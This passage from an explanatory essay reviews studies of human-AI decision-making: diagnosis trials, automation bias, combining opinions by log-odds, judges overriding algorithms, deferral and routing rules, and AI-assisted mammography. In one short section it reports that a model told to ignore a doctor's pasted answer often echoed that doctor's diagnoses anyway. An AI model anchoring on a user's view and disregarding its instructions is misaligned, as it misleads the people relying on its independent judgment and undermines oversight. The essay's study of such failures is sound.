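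Forcing can fail altogether. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

### Doctors with the AI first and second

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports the best direct comparison in medicine. Seventy American doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had set up for collaboration. The model gave its own analysis, listed where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor's, and criticised each diagnosis.

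In one group, 27 doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. In the other, 43 doctors answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google or medical databases, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| Who worked on the case | Average score |
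|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctors first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then doctors | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

(The paper's summary gives 90% for the AI alone, apparently because it uses the median of 89.5%.)

The AI helped both the people who saw its answer first and those who formed their own view first. The three-point difference between the groups could be chance, since the researchers had planned the trial to detect a difference of ten. Seeing the AI first was 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps, the part of the score that matters most to a patient, and this difference was statistically significant. Neither group beat the AI alone, so the trial shows augmentation without complementarity, though the AI's score is based on only 30 answers.

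The "without AI" score comes from the first attempts of doctors who knew that help was coming, so, as in the kidney trial, the gains may be somewhat overstated.

Answering first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 when seeing the AI first, a difference that could be due to chance. In the answer-first group, the AI's advice improved the score for diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%.

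#### The AI can anchor too

Doctors who answered first had to paste their own answers into the chat along with the case. Everett and colleagues later examined 58 cases and found that the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not seen the doctor's answer. The researchers had told the model to ignore what the doctor wrote, but it did not always do so.

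That 3% is oddly low for doctors who had read the AI's list before writing their own and might have borrowed from it. The comparison needs repeating on more cases, but its result fits the evidence on sycophancy. The same remedy applies here, which is that a person who answers first should not tell the AI their answer until it has given its own.

### When the AI starts to fail

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, tested whether answering before seeing the AI's answer is most useful when the AI breaks down. The idea is that the person would notice more and more disagreements. The figures here come from a commentary on the experiment, *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026).

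Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with help from an AI. The researchers cut the AI's reliability in steps, from 90% to 60%, 50% and then 0%, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the AI had got worse, and 18 did so when asked directly.

One group of physicians formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer. This did not improve their performance, and in the last block they scored 52%, compared with 65% for physicians who saw the AI's answer first. With so few physicians, the 13-point gap could quite possibly be due to chance, but Neely does not address this.

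The last block was unusual because the sounds deliberately did not match what the physicians saw on the screen. This may have made their own first answers less accurate too. If a physician and a broken AI make the same mistake, their agreement looks like confirmation. The experiment also tested only one skill, 38% of the physicians were still in training, and few real systems fail so suddenly. Although the experiment does not prove that answering first is harmful, it is evidence against relying on that practice to detect a malfunction. Better ways to detect one are to feed in cases with known answers and track the AI's errors over many decisions.

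### Automation bias or bad information

Researchers also disagree about what these experiments measure. In an earlier trial by Qazi and colleagues, physicians who received wrong AI advice scored 14 percentage points lower than those who did not. They attributed this to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that it is the ordinary effect of bad information rather than a bias, since doctors would also do worse with a faulty lab report.

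The reply has a good point, because you can't tell from a lower score whether anyone looked for evidence against the AI's advice. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving two groups the same wrong advice, telling one group it came from an AI and the other that it came from a colleague. It could also record whether doctors went back to the evidence. The harm to the patient is the same either way, but the explanation matters for choosing a remedy. Making doctors think harder helps if they are skipping checks they could have done, but not if they have no way to tell that the advice is wrong.

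A later trial tested a remedy that does not depend on answering first. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and deliberately put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. The remedy was a "nudge" that combined a reminder of how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests with an accuracy rating for each recommendation. The rating came with a red, amber or green light and was based on the average verdict of three other AI models.

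Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The title credits this to reduced automation bias, but the traffic light also marked which recommendations were suspect, and that new information would help even an unbiased doctor. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would therefore expect this result. Half the advice in the trial contained planted errors, which other models may detect more easily than the mistakes that models share.

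### When to answer first

Whether to form your own view first depends partly on how much time you have. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to imagine being city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had polluted. They had seven documents of varying quality and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying their decision. They could use GPT-4o for the first third of the time, throughout, for the last third or not at all. The essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and for citing and judging the sources.

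With 10 minutes, people who had the AI at the start averaged 3.8 points, compared with 2.75 for people without it. With 30 minutes, those who began alone tended to do better. People who had the AI from the start also remembered less of the documents than people without it, which suggests they read less closely. People who used the AI only at the end made about as many arguments in their essays as people who never had it, but their essays were more balanced.

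The evidence for answering first is strongest for open-ended work that the person has time to do properly and needs to understand afterwards, such as a strategy paper or a decision they will have to defend. The AI can then look for missing arguments and counterarguments. For a first draft due in ten minutes, starting with the AI is better.

The case for answering first is weaker on questions with a single right answer. Answering first can raise accuracy if the AI is often wrong and the person is good enough at the task to notice, as when a specialist uses a new tool with a 30% error rate. A beginner using an AI that is right 97% of the time will probably get more answers right by seeing the AI's answer first, though they may learn less. Nobody has shown that answering first works better for specialists in general, and the veterinary radiologists, who were specialists, gained nothing measurable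 from it.

Answering first also provides the record of unaided answers, but a person doesn't have to answer first every time to build one. A radiologist who reads one scan in ten before seeing the AI's result will build up a useful record with a tenth of the effort.

The main reason is worth writing down along with the answer and a confidence level, because it gives the person something to check when the AI disagrees. Someone who wrote "fracture, 80%, dark line across the bone" can look at that line on the scan again instead of just defending or dropping their answer.

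## Weighing your judgment against the AI's when you disagree

Someone who writes down an answer and then gets a different one from the AI has two opinions to combine. Most people do this by intuition. For questions with two possible answers, an exact method shows how much weight each opinion should get and when it makes sense to overrule the AI.

### Adding up evidence with log-odds

Suppose you are 70% sure that the answer is B, the AI gives B a 90% probability, and you and the AI used different evidence. Averaging gives 80%, which is too low, because your additional evidence for B does not weaken the AI's evidence.

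The right calculation uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A probability of 70% is odds of 70/30, or 2.33, and 90% is odds of 9. If both answers were equally likely at the start and your evidence is independent of the AI's, you multiply the odds to get 21, which is a probability of 21/22, or about 95%. Independent means that someone who already knew the right answer would learn nothing about the AI's evidence from yours.

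Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

| Probability | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 0 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 1.39 | 2.20 | 2.94 | 4.60 |

In the example, 0.85 + 2.20 = 3.05, which converts back to 95%.

Evidence for the other answer counts as negative. If you are 70% sure of A and the AI is 90% sure of B, the total for B is 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35, which is a probability of about 79%. B is the better choice, but there is still about a one in five chance that you were right.

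You should first correct the AI's stated confidence against its record. If it is right only 64% of the time when it states 90% confidence, like one of the invented AIs earlier, its answer gets log-odds of 0.58. Your log-odds of 0.85 for A are now larger, so you should keep your answer, with 57% confidence.

The method also needs a correction when one answer was more likely from the start, because both opinions already include that fact. The log-odds of the starting probability, or base rate, should count only once:

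combined log-odds = yours + the AI's − the base rate's

For example, if one patient in ten has a disease, and you and the AI each put this patient's chance at 30%, the combined log-odds are −0.85 − 0.85 + 2.20 = 0.50, or 62%. Each of you found evidence that tripled the patient's chance, and the combined evidence makes the disease more likely than not. Without the 2.20 correction, the sum would give 16%.

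### When you and the AI have the same evidence

A doctor and an AI that have looked at the same scan do not have independent evidence, and adding their log-odds counts the scan twice. Kong and colleagues, whose analysis of the ChatBench data came up earlier, work out how much to take off. They define overlap as the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. If the two are equally capable, the ideal weight on each opinion is

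1 / (1 + overlap)

If half the evidence is shared, each weight is 1/1.5, or 0.67. When you are 70% sure of B and the AI is 90% sure of B, the total log-odds fall from 3.05 to 2.03, which is a probability of about 88%.

This is lower than the AI's own 90%, even though you agree with it, because the weights in effect subtract 1.02 for the shared evidence. That is more than your whole 0.85, so whatever you alone know must point slightly away from B.

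In the disagreement, the same weights reduce the AI's lead from 1.35 to 0.90 and the chance that B is right from 79% to 71%. Overlap between equally capable parties never changes which answer is more likely, because it shrinks both weights by the same amount.

Overlap between your evidence and the AI's matters more when the AI has more evidence than you do. If the AI has twice as much, including four fifths of yours, the ideal weights are 0.88 for its judgment and 0.29 for yours. If it has all of your evidence, the ideal weight for your judgment is zero, however sure you feel.

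These weights depend on bell-curve assumptions, and few people can measure their overlap with an AI. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg also proved that some fixed rules, including adding log-odds, can fail in the worst case. Adding log-odds is still a better starting point than a feeling, because it forces you to ask what you and the AI have each seen.

### How counting twice can hurt

The ideal weights describe a perfect reasoner, so Kong and colleagues add two more quantities, awareness and trust, to describe real people. Awareness is how much of the overlap a person notices, from 0 to 1. Trust multiplies the weight the person gives the AI's evidence, so a trust of 1 gives the ideal weight and 0.5 gives half of it.

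With no awareness, a more accurate AI can make a person less accurate. Suppose someone judges each case from ten equally useful clues and is right 76% of the time. The AI uses some of the same clues and no others, and the person adds its opinion as if it were new. The model then gives these figures:

| Clues the AI uses | AI alone | Person with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.0% |
| 1 | 58.8% | 75.2% |
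| 3 | 65.1% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 76.0% | 76.0% |

When the AI uses three clues instead of one, its judgments get better but the person's get worse. The person now counts three of the ten clues twice, so a misleading clue among those three distorts their judgment more. When the AI uses all ten, every clue is counted twice, so their relative weights are balanced again.

Someone who ignores the overlap loses only about one percentage point of accuracy, and the loss disappears once the AI has enough new evidence. If a tenth of the AI's evidence is new, the loss disappears when the AI alone is about 74% accurate. Trusting the AI too little also reduces the loss, so someone who ignores overlap can be more accurate with less than the "ideal" trust.

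Overlap was too low for this to happen in ChatBench. Kong and colleagues estimate the overlap at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama. By subject, they estimate it at about 20% in maths, 4% in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. They could not determine from the data how aware people were of the overlap.

Too little trust in the AI was the bigger problem. People gave its evidence 0.285 of the ideal weight, which amounts to treating 90% as 65%. Someone who was 70% sure of A would therefore have kept A when the AI was 90% sure of B, although B had a 79% chance of being right. Setting trust to the right level would have added 2.6 points with GPT-4o, as reported earlier, but nothing with Llama.

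The figure of about a quarter probably overstates how stubborn people were. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence by its success rate on each question over up to 50 attempts. The workers saw only one conversation, so they couldn't have known which questions GPT-4o nearly always got right.

### Radiologists with a better AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weight in an experiment with 227 radiologists. The radiologists estimated the chance that patients had various problems visible on a chest X-ray. Sometimes they also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI, which had only the X-ray, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

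Seeing the AI's probabilities did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's. Their accuracy improved when the AI gave a problem a probability near zero and fell when the probability was in the middle of the range, and the two effects cancelled out. Clinical history improved their accuracy by about 4%, so they could use information the AI lacked.

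Agarwal and colleagues compared several models of how the radiologists reached their estimates. In the model that fitted best, the radiologists made two errors. The first was giving the AI too little weight, 0.26 compared with 0.88 for their own view. Someone who gives good evidence too little weight still moves in the right direction, only not far enough, so this error can't explain the harm.

The harm comes from the second error, in which radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own. Suppose one patient in ten has a certain problem. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and estimates a 50% chance of the problem, while the AI estimates 40%. To someone who had not seen the X-ray, 40% would be a warning, because it is four times the average. But the radiologist has already counted the shadow, which the AI probably picked up too, so the AI's lower figure should if anything be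 reassuring. A radiologist who takes it as a separate warning will go above 50%. On average, the radiologists raised their estimates when the AI's figure was between 20% and 60%, where an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. The researchers estimate that ignoring the overlap leads to an adjustment in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings.

The averages cover big differences between radiologists, 48% of whom did better with the AI. Experience and accuracy without the AI did not predict who would do better with it. Agarwal and colleagues cite a later analysis by Martin in which radiologists with a more accurate idea of their own ability gained more from the AI.

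This AI dates from 2019 and gave probabilities without reasons, so the result may not carry over to language models, as the researchers acknowledge. They also had no certain diagnoses to score against, so they used the combined opinion of five specialists.

### When professionals overrule an algorithm

In a large American city, an algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or getting arrested again and recommended release or detention, but bail judges made the decision. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones, according to the NBER research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

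In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether these overrides made decisions more accurate. A judge who detains more people will see less misconduct regardless of skill, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm releasing the same share of defendants. Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but cases reached the judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate it from similar defendants who had come before more lenient judges.

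On average, the overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The two groups of judges also had similar politics and years of experience, though the weaker judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement.

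The better judges seem to have differed from the others in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' decisions from the first one's data alone. The better judges made better decisions than the ones it predicted for them, so the extra information they used must have helped. The weaker judges did worse than their predicted decisions, which suggests that the extra information was mostly noise for them.

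In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and ability to pay, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also influenced by unrelated cases. Their release rates fell by as much as 12 percentage points after they heard that someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, whereas the better judges showed no such drop.

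This explanation is less certain than the 90/10 split, and the researchers call it suggestive. The split held up when they measured misconduct in other ways.

They also cite studies of other professions. Managers who often overrode a hiring algorithm made worse hires, and when doctors departed from guidelines on an irregular heartbeat, most of the departures had no measurable justification. But doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more.

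### A test for an override

The log-odds weights lead to a simple test. If the AI has all your evidence, your opinion should count for nothing, and it gains weight only through what you know and the AI does not. So before overruling an AI that is usually more accurate than you, name a fact that

1. the AI did not have, and
2. is much more common when your answer is right than when the AI's is.

How much more common the fact has to be depends on how sure the AI is. If the AI is 90% sure, the odds are 9 to 1 in favor of its answer, so the fact has to be more than nine times as common when your answer is right as when the AI's is right for yours to become the more likely one.

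Suppose an AI gives a 90% chance that a client will pay an invoice on time, and you have just heard that the client has filed for bankruptcy. If bankruptcy is 50 times as common among clients who don't pay on time as among those who do, the odds of payment drop from 9:1 to 9:50, or a chance of about 15%. That is low enough to justify overriding the AI. If you had instead learned only that the client was rude on the phone, and rudeness is one and a half times as common among those who don't pay on time, the odds would drop only to 6:1. The chance of payment would still be 86%, too close to the AI's estimate to justify overriding it. These ratios are usually guesses, but a rough guess is enough to distinguish evidence as strong as a bankruptcy from evidence as weak as rudeness.

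The fact also has to add to the information the AI already had. If the AI's data showed that the client was months behind on every bill, the bankruptcy adds less.

With a chatbot, you can often supply the missing fact and ask again in a new conversation, without revealing which answer you prefer. If the answer changes, you no longer have anything to override. If it stays the same, you can check whether the explanation deals with the fact or just mentions it.

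The test is too strict when you can point to a mistake in the AI's work, such as a misread figure, a skipped step or the lost deliveries in the inventory game. It is also too strict when your own record on this type of case is better than the AI's, because you may be noticing something real that you can't put into words.

Passing the test does not guarantee a good override, since the weaker judges also knew things that the algorithm did not. It helps to record the fact behind each override and score the overrides once the outcomes are known. On questions with two possible answers, more than half of the overrides must be right to meet the break-even condition. The failed overrides will show which kinds of fact to stop using.

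### Letting a formula combine the answers

An organisation can collect the person's and the AI's opinions separately and combine them with a formula, instead of asking the person to weigh the AI's opinion. In the radiology experiment, the AI alone had an AUROC of 0.85. When Agarwal and colleagues used a formula to combine its probabilities with the radiologists' unaided estimates, the AUROC was 0.88. The radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's did not, but the radiologists lost this benefit when they combined the opinions themselves.

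Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, tested a formula on 4,800 distorted photographs of things such as bears, boats and ovens. Five image classifiers and 145 people labelled the pictures separately. The researchers used pictures with known answers to fit the formula, estimating how accurate each party was and how strongly their judgments correlated. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, and about 0.7 between two people or two classifiers.

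Because of that lower correlation, a person and a classifier together could beat either a pair of people or a pair of classifiers. A classifier could therefore help a person more than a second person would, even if the classifier was less accurate. But this worked only if the person and the classifier were about equally accurate on their own.

Confidence ratings also helped. On the most distorted pictures, combining only the person's and the AI's labels gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding both confidence ratings and correcting for the mistakes each typically made raised accuracy to 74.8%. People rated their confidence only as low, medium or high, which takes a second or two.

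Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, did something similar for medical diagnosis, where there are thousands of possible answers. They had 40,762 lists of diagnoses that physicians had given for 2,133 written cases, and got lists for the same cases from five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Each diagnosis scores

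weight of the source / position on its list

and the diagnosis with the highest total comes first. The weights come from each source's accuracy on other cases.

Suppose a doctor with a weight of 1 lists a blood clot in the lung first and pneumonia second. An AI that is more accurate, with a weight of 1.2, lists heart failure first, the blood clot second and pneumonia third. Dividing each weight by the diagnosis's rank and adding the results gives the clot 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, heart failure 1.2 and pneumonia 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. The clot has the highest score, even though the AI ranked it second.

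Adding one physician improved the results of every model, including those that were better than most physicians. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual physician included it 30% to 38% of the time. When a physician and a model both put a wrong diagnosis first, they usually chose different ones, so their errors rarely reinforced each other. The gain was smallest for the best model, and all five models are now old, so a current one may gain less from a physician. Zöller and colleagues also expect smaller gains in real clinics, because the cases had probably been selected for their teaching value.

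Using a formula to combine human and AI predictions can also make them less accurate. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared people and language models at predicting how well new ventures would do. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the results. Combining them with the best human's predictions lowered the correlation to 0.67. The methods were simple, such as adding up rankings, and can give a much weaker forecaster too much weight. Even combining the best pair of models raised the correlation by only 0.03, which could be chance.

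*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) identifies informative confidence and low error overlap as the two requirements for a gain from combining judgments. A weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more than a stronger but redundant one, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026). Under Kong and colleagues' assumptions, adding an independent person who is right only 65% of the time raises an AI's accuracy from 80% to 82.3%. Adding a second AI that is also right 80% of the time, but shares nine tenths of the first one's evidence, raises it to only 80.6%.

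Formulas have done better than unaided judgment in these studies, but they need cases with known answers to learn the weights from, and people must give their own answers before seeing the AI's. A formula can also account for an unusual fact only if the person's answer or confidence reflects it. An organisation that uses a formula for ordinary cases can still allow overrides that pass the test above.

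### Why some studies find too much trust and others too little

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence that people rely on AI too much, including in medical diagnosis, but the radiologists and the ChatBench workers gave AI too little weight. Both findings can be right, because the ideal weight depends on the AI. The ChatBench workers sided with GPT-4o too seldom, but if it had been wrong in most disagreements, they would have sided with it far too often. Many experimenters also plant a large number of wrong answers, which gives people more chances to follow one.

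The same people can also make both mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall, but they shifted toward its vague predictions when they should have kept their original estimates or moved them in the opposite direction. From those cases alone, researchers would have concluded that the radiologists trusted the AI too much.

Experience matters as well as time pressure. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, people typically take up only about 30% of the advice they receive. The more experienced pathologists in the study relied on the AI less than the others did. Experience may therefore protect people from bad advice but also lead them to reject some good advice.

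The weight people give an AI may also have little to do with how accurate they think it is. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail cases in which only some judges' decisions came with an explicit recommendation. In borderline cases, lenient recommendations made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes how risky a decision is for the judge, presumably because a judge who followed it is easier to defend if something goes wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

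An organisation can find out whether its staff lean towards the AI or their own judgment by comparing how often they side with the AI in disagreements with how often it is right, as described earlier for reliance loss. Staff who side with the AI more often than it is right are relying on it too much only if those cases contained information they could have used to tell when it was wrong.

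## Dividing cases and tasks between people and AI

In the arrangements described so far, a person and an AI work on the same case and somebody reconciles their answers. An organisation can instead divide the cases beforehand, so that the AI handles some alone and people handle the rest. It can also divide the parts of a single case between people and the AI.

### The deferral rule

A deferral rule gives each case to whoever is more likely to get it right:

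send the case to a person if P(person is right on it) ≥ P(AI is right on it)

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that errors are fewest when each case goes to whichever of the person or the AI is more likely to get it right. If the person's time is expensive, they should get a case only when their chance of being right exceeds the AI's by enough to justify the expense.

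Older systems used a cruder rule, in which the AI passed on every case where its confidence fell below a fixed level. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, objected that this ignores who receives the case. They imagined an AI that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, and often misses the kind without pigment. Passing those cases to a doctor helps only if the doctor is better at them, and the doctor may be worse. Here are invented figures for 100 patients:

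| Type of case | Patients | AI right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmented | 80 | 95% | 90% |
| Unpigmented | 10 | 60% | 50% |
| Patients the doctor has followed for years | 10 | 85% | 95% |

If the AI passes every case below 80% confidence to the doctor, the doctor gets the unpigmented cases and the overall score is 89.5%, lower than the 90.5% the AI would score alone. The deferral rule leaves those cases with the AI and gives the doctor the familiar patients instead, which raises the overall score to 91.5%.

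Madras and colleagues called their method "learning to defer". They found that it could also make decisions fairer, for example by sending a decision-maker fewer cases from a group they are biased against. However, they simulated the decision-makers, because data on real ones were hard to get.

Mozannar and Sontag add that developers should train the AI for the cases it will handle. Suppose an expert makes no mistakes on the larger of two groups of cases. A simple model that learns from both groups may do badly on each, while one that ignores the expert's group can learn the other group well.

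Deferral is difficult because it requires knowing both probabilities before anyone has solved the case. An organisation can estimate them from past cases, sorted by type and by the AI's confidence, but this won't find the errors that the AI makes with high confidence on ordinary-looking cases. The AI may also have no way to detect when the person has information it lacks.

With deferral, also, no one sees how people would have done on the cases the AI handles. A small random share of those cases is therefore worth sending to people anyway, as with the lender's rejected applicants.

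### Routing by confidence

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected 1,886 questions that tested knowledge, factual accuracy, and the ability to read long texts and detect deception. More than 420 online workers and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered them. The researchers left out 300 questions that the model nearly always got right, used some of the others to set the routing rules, and tested them on the remaining 952.

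On those 952 questions, people's majority answer was right 49.9% of the time and the AI was right 68.9% of the time. The best rules for choosing between them scored 69.3%, a gain of about four questions over the AI alone. The study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small. The best rules also used people's confidence, so people had to answer every question first, which removes most of the work that deferral is meant to save.

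People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing would have scored only about 78%. Xu and colleagues attribute the rest of the shortfall to the AI's confidence, which was similar for right and wrong answers. On the deception questions, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.5.

Their other figures suggest a further reason, which is that the questions that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. The AI scored only 37.7% on the questions where it was least confident, so low confidence did point to questions it tended to get wrong. But individual people scored 28.4% on the same questions, compared with 43.5% overall, so sending those questions to people would have made the results worse.

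The researchers then showed people the AI's two most likely answers to these low-confidence questions, each with a short explanation. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, ahead of the AI by less than one question out of the 122 tested. It rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the smaller gain could be chance. Since the AI was wrong on 62% of these questions, about two thirds of the total gain came from people adopting its correct answers. People also tended to favour the first suggestion over the second, even when the second was right.

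These were lay people, and experts might have added much more on the graduate-level science questions, for example. Dividing questions by type may also be more promising than dividing them by confidence. People looking for deception were good at noticing social manipulation and everyday signs of fraud, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats and sabotage hidden in routine operations. Xu and colleagues found this pattern by reading through the results and have not yet tested a rule based on it.

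### Automate, assist or split

Confidence worked better in a fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025). Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the radiology experiment in the previous section. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true and earned a bonus for each right answer. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each statement was true, and the researchers calibrated these estimates.

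An organisation that wants to use such an AI can automate every case, show people the AI's probability on every case, hide it, simplify it, or automate only some cases. Testing every combination would take too many experiments, so Agarwal and colleagues measured one curve, *V*(*x*), the chance that a person judges a statement correctly after seeing the AI's probability *x* that it is true.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's probability. When it was 50%, following the AI would have been right half the time, but people were right 62% of the time. When it was 81%, following the AI would have been right 81% of the time and people were right 79% of the time. In general, the AI alone did better than people when its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and people did better in between, so the best policy is to automate the cases in those two outer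 ranges and give people the rest.

The curve also predicts how well people will do under arrangements nobody has tried. Suppose the AI handles the cases it is confident about, and people get the rest without seeing its probabilities, knowing only that 57% of the statements they receive are true. *V*(0.57) is 64%, so they should get about 64% of them right. Combining this with the AI's expected score on its own share predicts how well the whole system will do.

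In a second stage, about 2,000 other people tried five arrangements:

| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
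| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its help | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

(The 73.5% is the first-stage score for the same arrangement. The times are averages over all statements, including automated ones.)

The last arrangement achieved complementarity, beating the AI's solo score of 73.3% by 1.6 points, a statistically significant gain. It also took less than half as much human time as showing people the AI's probability on every statement. Showing people the probability on the cases they kept made no significant difference, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases.

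The predictions were within 1.6 points of the results. The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, which is not quite true. Statements that were easy for the AI were also slightly easier for people, which probably explains why people without the AI scored higher than predicted. A simpler method, which uses people's unaided scores to predict their scores with help, would have done worse. It predicts 61% accuracy on statements with the lowest of the three probability levels, where people scored 73%.

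People lost accuracy on cases where the AI was confident because they overruled it too often. In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), Moehring describes people overriding the AI even when its confidence was 95%. The researchers attribute this mostly to people's overconfidence in their own knowledge. The radiologists, by contrast, had given the AI too little weight, perhaps because professionals know their own abilities better but are less open to outside advice.

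This division succeeded where Xu's failed because people were better than the AI on the cases it was unsure about. They could search the web and used outside sources for most statements, while GPT-4o had no internet access.

That advantage shrinks as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which scored 86.4% alone. The best policy would send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy by only 0.4 points, or about four more correct answers for every 139 statements people judge. If people decided every statement with the new model's help, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. The researchers did not test this on people, but assumed they would respond to the new model's probabilities as they had to the old one's. They also checked 20 of the new model's apparent errors and found that the answer key was wrong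 or ambiguous in 12, so the model's true accuracy is probably higher.

### Breast-cancer screening

The best test of dividing cases on real patients is MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening. In ordinary screening there, two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this double reading or to a system in which an AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist then read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

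The AI determined only which mammograms a second radiologist would read. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this cut the reading workload by 44% and that screening found 29% more cancers. A 44% cut implies that only about one mammogram in eight got a second reader. The false-positive rate did not rise, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

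Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them is not enough to show that women are better off. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) therefore gives the final results for interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one is due. These include cancers that the radiologists missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

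The trial was designed to test whether the AI system was noninferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance, and the system met that standard. The 12% reduction in AusDoc's title is less certain. With about 53,000 women in each group, it comes to roughly 82 cancers compared with 93, a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI group also had 27% fewer interval cancers of some more aggressive types, which is encouraging but based on even smaller numbers.

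The trial halved the reading for most mammograms in a working screening programme without missing more cancers, which is a strong result. But no group had its mammograms read by the AI alone, so the trial can't establish complementarity. It also can't separate the benefit of reallocating the second reader from any effect the AI's scores had on how radiologists read.

### Splitting a task into parts

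Some work divides more naturally within a case than between cases. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, propose dividing it according to three mental functions:

| Function | Work for the AI | Work for people |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Keep track of goals and constraints, point out contradictions, suggest alternatives | Set the goals, weigh competing values, approve important decisions |
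| Memory | Store and retrieve past decisions, with their sources | Check the sources, add know-how that nobody has written down |
| Attention | Watch large amounts of data and flag anything unusual | Judge which warnings matter and deal with unclear cases |

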